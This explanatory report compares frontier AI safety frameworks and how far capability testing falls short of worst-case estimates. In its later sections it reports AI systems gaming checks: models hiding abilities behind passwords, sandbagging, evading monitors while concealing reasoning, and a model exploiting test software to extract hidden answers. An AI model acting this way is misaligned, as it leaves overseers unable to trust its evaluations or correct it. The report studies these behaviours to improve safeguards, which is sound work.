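A company can avoid some of the false precision by reporting the largest margin at which a release would still pass. With the original filters, the example release fails if the true bypass rate is more than 2.5 times the measured rate; with the improved filters, the limit is 10 times. Reviewers who disagree about whether the right factor is 4 or 7 can still agree that the original release was too risky and the improved one acceptable. If some reviewers choose a factor below the limit and others choose one above it, the company needs more evidence or better safeguards.

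When even rough numbers are unavailable, Campos and colleagues allow a risk tolerance that describes the harm in words and gives only its probability as a number. They would also accept a security level in place of a continuous measure of protection against theft. The arithmetic is impossible with these substitutes, but a framework can still specify which uncertainty each margin covers.

### A checklist for judging a framework

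These questions apply whether a framework uses numbers or descriptions:

1. Does it set a limit on unsafeguarded capability and another on deployed risk, and say what the company must do when a model exceeds either one?
2. Does the limit on deployed risk state a severity, a probability and a period of time?
3. Can an outsider tell whether the safeguards are good enough? *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent as one measurable requirement.
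4. Does it explain why a model at the capability threshold, with safeguards that only just meet their own threshold, would stay within the risk limit?
5. Does each margin cover a named uncertainty, and does that uncertainty have only one margin within each check?
6. Does it specify how hard evaluators and red teams must try, so that an easy test cannot produce a better result?
7. Does it assess stolen weights separately from public use, and add the two risks together?
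8. Did the company fix the limits and margins before it saw the model's results?
9. Does it say who accepts the remaining risk? *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends a named "risk owner", who must either accept what is left or spend more on reducing it.
10. Does it require a new assessment, and restrictions if necessary, when a jailbreak spreads or somebody finds a better way to elicit the model's abilities?

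## What current frontier safety frameworks check, and with what margins

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each measure what a model can do and then judge the risk that remains after their safeguards. They set different requirements for the second check, and none of them gives a numerical margin for it.

The companies revise these documents often. Google's current framework is version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI still uses the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to apply parts of it to new laws. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still lists version 3.4, from July, as current.

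### What triggers action

Google sets "critical capability levels", each the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nothing restrained it. Evaluators test a new model before its first external deployment, and test later versions if their abilities have grown materially. Version 3.1 of its framework added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and one for models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches the second level once Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. This definition is somewhat cautious because doubt alone is enough for a model to reach the level.

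OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. It tracks an area only if the threat is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with earlier tools such as those of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. OpenAI also calls for a new assessment when the ways people can use an existing model change significantly, for example when customers are allowed to fine-tune it.

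OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are unusually concrete. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

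Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model reaches it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic could therefore bring the same model back under the threshold by removing its access.

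The fourth threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9, a doubled year would bring a factor of 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

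Because expectations count, a company can cross the threshold before any model has the ability in question. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

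### What permits deployment

If a model reaches none of Google's levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable without looking at its safeguards. If it reaches a level that concerns misuse, Google must judge before external release that the residual risk after safeguards is acceptable and that security around the weights is adequate. Critical levels, unlike tracked levels, also call for a safety case. For internal use, Google assesses the residual risk of misalignment but not of deliberate misuse by staff, which it believes background checks and access restrictions already address.

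Google recommends a security level for each critical capability, using a scale that RAND devised for protecting model weights. It recommends a slightly strengthened version of level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate that research. But Google may accept a lower level if it judges the existing protection adequate.

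For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose a narrower release, and the company's leadership decides. For a Critical model, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security the model needs. Of the rules in the three frameworks, this one comes closest to a cap on capability itself, though OpenAI can lift the halt by writing that specification. The rule became relevant in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

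Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the industry should do. For a model that could help people make known weapons, it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained to block help with such weapons. Its recommendation for the whole industry is more general. Developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

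The company instead bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it must analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat after safeguards and discuss whether models have crossed the relevant thresholds. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what may go ahead.

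Crossing a threshold therefore does not automatically stop anything at Anthropic, and the policy sets no limit on remaining risk that applies regardless of benefits. However, the reports cover all publicly deployed models, whether or not Anthropic thinks they have crossed a threshold. This avoids one weakness of checking in sequence, where a mistake about capability can mean that the remaining risk is never assessed.

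Anthropic's latest risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened after Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its filters. The gap did not change what the models could do, so a capability threshold would have missed it.

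Anthropic can also hold a model back even when no rule requires it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for models that capable. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pause gives researchers six more weeks and that Amodei may extend it in January. Anthropic had also limited internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The pause is good evidence that an unquantified check on safeguards can delay a valuable product. But outsiders do not know what standard the filters failed, so in January they will not be able to tell whether the filters improved or the standard changed.

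### Where the margins are

Google has the clearest margin on capability. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each critical level, so that a model should trigger a response before a later version reaches that level. The gap, which Google calls a safety buffer, covers one stated uncertainty, which is how much a model might improve before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, evaluators can test more often or move the alert threshold.

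Google can also move its alert threshold in the other direction. When a model crosses the threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level. If it is "still distant" and the risk remains acceptable, Google may respond by updating the threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has crossed it, and Google does not specify by how much.

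Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous capability. Anthropic tested at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, which would have left a factor of 1.5 for mistakes even if a model grew by the full fourfold between tests. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold gap, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the figure in October 2024. It also replaced a rule that evaluators should use 1 percent of the training compute on elicitation, asking them instead to match the effort expected of real adversaries.

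OpenAI's margins are mostly rules for doubtful cases. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, OpenAI says evaluators should either find a method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds "appropriate safety margins" to the decision on residual risk. But the only example OpenAI gives there is about capability. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

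The margin in that example is probably effective, because it makes OpenAI add safeguards before anyone has proved they are necessary. But it doesn't allow for safeguards that work less well than expected, such as filters that stop fewer attacks in use than in testing.

### Rivals and baselines

All three companies allow a competitor's behaviour to affect their decisions, but on very different terms.

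Google uses two baselines. It defines its misuse levels by the harm a model could add to a world without generative AI, a baseline that stays fixed. When it judges residual risk, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe biological attack would be 1 percent without generative AI, is 3 percent with rival models on sale, and would be 3.1 percent after Google released a similar one. Against the first baseline, models of this kind have tripled the risk, and Google's would reach the critical level. Its release might still be acceptable against the second, because it adds only a tenth of a percentage point. A rival's poor safeguards could therefore help Google's model pass the second check, and could also justify weaker security around the weights. Google sets no limit on how far this reasoning can lower its protections.

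OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, and if lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could undercut the other. A third company that followed no such rule could still lower the minimum for both, because the comparison is with whichever rival triggered the adjustment. Only OpenAI's condition about overall risk could then prevent the reduction, and applying it requires a kind of estimate that OpenAI does not otherwise quantify.

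Anthropic deals with the problem mainly through disclosure and approval. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it, it must publish how its safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

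Rivals can also make Anthropic's limits stricter. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. Neither commitment covers the case in which several companies are close together and some are careless, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

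### Meta, Europe and California

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then works back to the scenarios that could produce them. Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios and the company cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. If the model would give significant help without enabling a whole scenario, Meta holds back release until safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate". The risk rating depends partly on how the model is released, so Meta's limit applies largely to the deployed configuration. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track.

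In the European Union, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, they define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, to which they may add risk estimates and other measures, and they decide in advance what makes a risk acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk (such as later gains in capability), errors in assessment (such as weak elicitation), and safeguards that fail or are circumvented. The Code lists these uncertainties more clearly than any of the companies do. Developers choose the size of the margin, and a single overall margin would be enough to comply.

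Under the Code, developers can follow a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no other features that would reasonably be expected to raise the risk. This comparison is safer than the one in the marginal-risk clauses because it uses a model whose risk the developer has reason to consider acceptable, rather than whatever a rival has released. OpenAI uses the rule when it decides, at least every six months, whether to update the report on its most capable models.

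California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. They must explain how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review both before deployment. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths and damage but sets no maximum probability for one, so it does not set a complete risk threshold. A company with a lax framework can comply by publishing and following it.

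OpenAI's thresholds are only loosely connected to the severity of harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes the billion-dollar figure from California's legal definition of catastrophe, which is hundreds of times lower than the figure in its Preparedness Framework. Yet its upper tiers for biology and cyberattacks repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If OpenAI had calculated the thresholds from severity, such a large change should have moved them.

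### The frameworks compared

None of the margins in this table is a number.

| Framework | What triggers action | What permits deployment | Where the margin is | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A tracked or critical capability level | Acceptable residual risk and adequate security; a safety case at critical levels | Alert thresholds before critical levels | No generative AI for misuse levels; other public models for residual risk |
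| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Cautious reading of capability tests | Tools of 2021 for biology; other developers' deployments for residual risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A new risk tier | Residual risk within acceptable levels | On residual risk, though the example concerns capability | Tools of 2021 for biology |
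| Anthropic, version 3.4 | One of four capability or usage thresholds | Executive approval after weighing remaining risk against benefits | Expected progress counts towards the research threshold | AI of 2023 for new weapons; absolute risk, sometimes with rivals' risk, for decisions |
| Meta, 2025 | Help with a listed catastrophic scenario | Moderate risk in the planned deployment | No numerical margin | Existing tools and resources |
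| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers set by the developer | Acceptable risk after a safety margin | One margin for capability, assessment and safeguards | The developer's own criteria; an earlier safe model for the lighter procedure |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds set by the developer | The developer's own review | None required | Left to the developer |

### Applying the checklist

Google and OpenAI each apply two checks in sequence. Anthropic also makes two assessments, but the second weighs risk against benefits instead of applying a limit. Reviewers can still consider the two assessments separately, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did in November. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have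 crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. These conclusions are compatible, and a framework with only one check could not have recorded both.

No framework properly separates the margin for capability from the margin for safeguards. Google has a margin for capability, but says only that its residual risk assessment could consider safeguard failure, without requiring an allowance for it. OpenAI applies its margin to residual risk but illustrates it with uncertainty about capability, so it is hard to tell whether the company has allowed for the same uncertainty twice or made no allowance for errors in the safeguards.

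No company quantifies a margin on residual risk or states the probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI comes closest to setting a risk threshold, because it defines severity by deaths and dollar losses.

None of the three companies' frameworks sets separate limits for ordinary failures, such as a cap on the share of legitimate requests that a filter may wrongly block. Google's tracked levels concern significant harm, so they are closer to the intermediate limit states that engineers sometimes add than to a serviceability check. Overblocking can still influence decisions, because Google wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and OpenAI wants its advisers' recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Inconvenience to ordinary users can therefore weigh directly against protection from catastrophe. In structural engineering, if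 a stronger beam made the ceiling too low, the designer would not accept a weaker one and would have to meet both requirements or change the building.

All three companies can change the second limit in response to a competitor's conduct. OpenAI's clause has the firmest minimum, Anthropic's has the most demanding approval process, and Google's has neither.

The results on the remaining questions are mixed. OpenAI says its leadership accepts the remaining risk, and Anthropic says its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". All three deal with theft of the weights, but only Anthropic's recommendation for the industry covers theft and product use in one argument, and Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following it. OpenAI has the best provision for changing circumstances. When it accepts a risk under the Frontier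 Governance Framework, it must record foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold. The discovery of a new jailbreak technique would be one such condition.

### Why developers avoid numbers, and what critics reply

Developers argue that the science of assessing AI risk is not ready. Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis because the methods are still developing. Anthropic found that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be far stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. OpenAI notes that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but cannot confirm one, so it considers all the evidence together.

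Anthropic's failed buffer is the best evidence for this position. The company set a number, tried to use it, and found that its tests could not support it. When nobody can measure a figure, people are tempted to pretend they have, and outsiders may find the false measurement harder to check than an honest verbal judgement. Measurement has since become more difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its then-current threshold for automated research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to do so for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. By August, according to rud.is, models had saturated Anthropic's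 best task-based research tests.

Critics reply that without a required level of confidence, a company has promised very little. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considers the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor, but complains that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so "sufficiently minimize" could mean almost anything.

Describing probabilities in words can also hide large differences between estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1 percent and 70 percent, which leaves a 0.3 percent chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail. Another might take them to mean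 5 percent and 55 percent, which leaves a 2.25 percent chance. Both readings fit the report's wording, but the second estimate is more than seven times the first.

Risk can also rise without changing its verbal rating. In an earlier report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Several such increases could occur before the label had to change. The reliance on labels is more disappointing because Anthropic had announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models.

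Outside review can partly make up for the lack of numbers by testing qualitative arguments. METR (2026) examined the research section of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic called the risk very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But METR needed private material to do this, and Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information. The Trust may request a full review at any time. It had not done so for the August report when thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and urged the Trust to request a review next time.

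The developers' argument is also stronger for capability than for safeguards. Nobody can yet say how much more training would take a model from helping a novice to replacing an expert, but a company can measure how many attacks get past its filters, how long its staff take to notice them, and how much of its traffic the filters cover. Anthropic has already set a measurable goal of this kind, which is for its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. A company could set a minimum performance for its filters and state an allowance for attackers who are better than its testers without estimating the probability of a pandemic.

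That would still leave each company to decide when its own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested in his November essay that new legislation could let a federal AI centre determine when a developer must pause.

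## How close elicitation comes to the worst case

A margin on capability has to cover whatever evaluators missed, so choosing its size requires some idea of how much they missed. Researchers have estimated part of this gap by giving models more attempts, better tools, further training or more computation, and measuring how much their scores rise.

One round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Breaking into a test network proves that a model has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators wrote a poor prompt or stopped too early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that even the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that established methods cannot give a high-confidence estimate of the worst case. Attackers also have more time than evaluators.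 METR (2026) points out that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, whereas the public can try new methods for as long as the model is available.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

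1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, the number used in Anthropic's ExploitBench trials, is about 5 percent, so evaluators would probably record a score of zero. That chance rises to 63 percent with 100 attempts and 95 percent with 300.

Many attackers could afford 300 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts the average cost of a long attempt at a hacking task at around $10 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). At that rate, 300 attempts would cost about $3,000.

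However, the formula can exaggerate the danger. A 1 percent average success rate may mean that the model always completes one task in 100 and never completes the other 99, however many times it tries. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out at once, but someone with 300 different plans for a laboratory procedure would have to carry them out to learn which one works.

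### Better tools and further training

People have often improved a model's capabilities after its developer finished training it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods such as web browsing, better prompts, and choosing the best of many generated answers. They expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A single typical method discovered after a test could have used up the 1.5-fold margin for error in Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

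Prompts and tools may not be enough if a model has learned to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password, and it could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. When the researchers had no examples and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) still often worked.

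In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the abilities harder to recover by training models to disrupt their own internal processing when the password was missing. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. An evaluation that relies on prompts could therefore miss an ability that a little training would reveal.

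These experiments were easier than a real evaluation in one respect, because the researchers knew what they had hidden and could tell when they had recovered all of it. Evaluators of a new model do not know the limit of its capabilities, and they may have no good examples to train it on if it surpasses human experts.

In 2025, OpenAI used this kind of testing in its decision to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they used reinforcement learning with a web browser, and for cybersecurity they trained the model on hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. The attack was probably stronger than most outsiders could have managed then, since OpenAI has unusual experience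 in training models. But OpenAI estimated the worst case using 2025 methods, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can apply later ones.

### More computation

Evaluators limit how much computation a model may use on a task, counted in tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what evaluators miss when the limit is too low. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tests of mathematics, medicine, software engineering and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of them it learned whether its answers were correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When an attempt grew too long, the test software replaced the earlier parts with a summary so the model could continue.

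| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

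The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gap between the medical test and the test of expert knowledge is still striking, because both started with low limits. McFadyen and colleagues think extra computation helps most where a model can search, check its work and revise it.

Models do better on hacking tasks when they can keep working for longer. On AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

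A low token limit hides a model's ability on the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs rise with the time a person would take. One AISI exercise simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. In AISI's earlier tests on this exercise and another that simulates an industrial control system, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. This gain required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

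Software engineering is different, at least at the token limits evaluators already use. METR (2026) tested whether models perform better with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, than with METR's general-purpose tools. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of statistical resamplings, about what chance would produce, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's limit to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. The comparison may slightly disadvantage Claude Code and Codex, because they were designed for use alongside a person and METR ran the models alone. The results are still good evidence that a competent general-purpose set-up can capture most of what specialised tools offer for this kind of work.

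### Models that recognise or game a test

More attempts and more tokens help only if the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail all 300 attempts.

In June 2026, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reason about its test environment. A model has to recognise a test before it can selectively hold back on it, though this observation does not show that Sol did so. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there.

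OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can do this but not that it tends to. They still weaken the common reassurance that anyone reading a model's reasoning would catch it sandbagging. Fine-tuning is the best-tested way to overcome sandbagging, but the password experiments used models that followed a fixed rule, and a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist differently. OpenAI's fallback is a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, but there is no established way to calculate one.

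Cheating can make a score almost meaningless in either direction. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model exploiting faults in the test software more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon on software tasks, here for a 50 percent success rate, in three ways:

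| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research.

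### How large a margin these results imply

For hacking, a company that tested with 2.5 million tokens would have needed to multiply the time horizon by a margin of at least 7 to cover what the same models could do with 50 million. For software engineering, a margin of 2 would have covered most of the known effects of tools and tokens, as well as the changes METR (2026) found when it remeasured 14 models with new tasks and new test software. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell. But the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 23 times the lowest, and no ordinary margin would have covered that disagreement, so in that case the company needs a better test.

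In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold gap equals about 13 months of progress, so a company using the low limit could have thought it was more than a year away from an ability its model already had.

Some evaluators express the margin as a period of time. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether further development would still pose low risk if the trend in time horizons were extrapolated aggressively over the next six months. It said it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend. On AISI's hacking tasks, six months of progress would multiply time horizons by 1.7 if they doubled every eight months and by 2.4 if they doubled every 4.7 months. AISI moved from the first estimate to the second between November 2025 and February 2026, so a company that fixed its factor in November would have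 found it too small within three months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend. The trend for the past year's models is also about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra computation.

Fixing the procedure and recalculating the margin for each model would be more sensible. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern held for four more doublings, the model would succeed just over half the time with 800 million tokens. AISI's most expensive attempts at the 50-million limit cost less than $60, so attempts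 with 800 million tokens might cost less than $1,000 each. A score of 30 percent should therefore not reassure a company much if its threshold is 50 percent. The company could decide in advance how much money an attacker might spend, test as far towards that amount as it can afford, and extrapolate the rest. The curve must flatten eventually, so the extrapolation becomes less reliable with each doubling.

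This procedure covers extra computation but not a hidden ability or a new kind of tool. For those, a rule that treats the threshold as crossed when there is doubt may work better than any number, and Astra is an encouraging example. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In the following weeks, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI then concluded that the model met the threshold, but work on the stronger safeguards had already begun.

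### When worst-case tests overstate the danger

Some tests give a model help that an attacker would lack. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests, and fell furthest in medicine, where models replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions multiplied success by 2.03 when the models were told which answers were correct and by 1.39 when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can run an exploit and see what happens, but much less so for somebody seeking expert advice.

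A model may also have seen a test's answers in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so memorised answers cannot explain its ability.

The gap between a test score and real harm is likely to be widest where a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices using models can also do well on tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on ten people without a scientific background, who answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training, who did computer-based tasks. Participants with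 AI access were roughly four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

The largest public laboratory trial found nothing like this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training.

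| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished that the trial could not settle the size of the effect. For the three core tasks, the confidence interval includes everything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, which suggests modest help. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, again with wide uncertainty. The trial does rule out, at least with the models of that summer, that novices with AI could usually do the laboratory work that seemed within reach based on the test scores. METR reports that this surprised most of the specialists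 and expert forecasters, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the risk.

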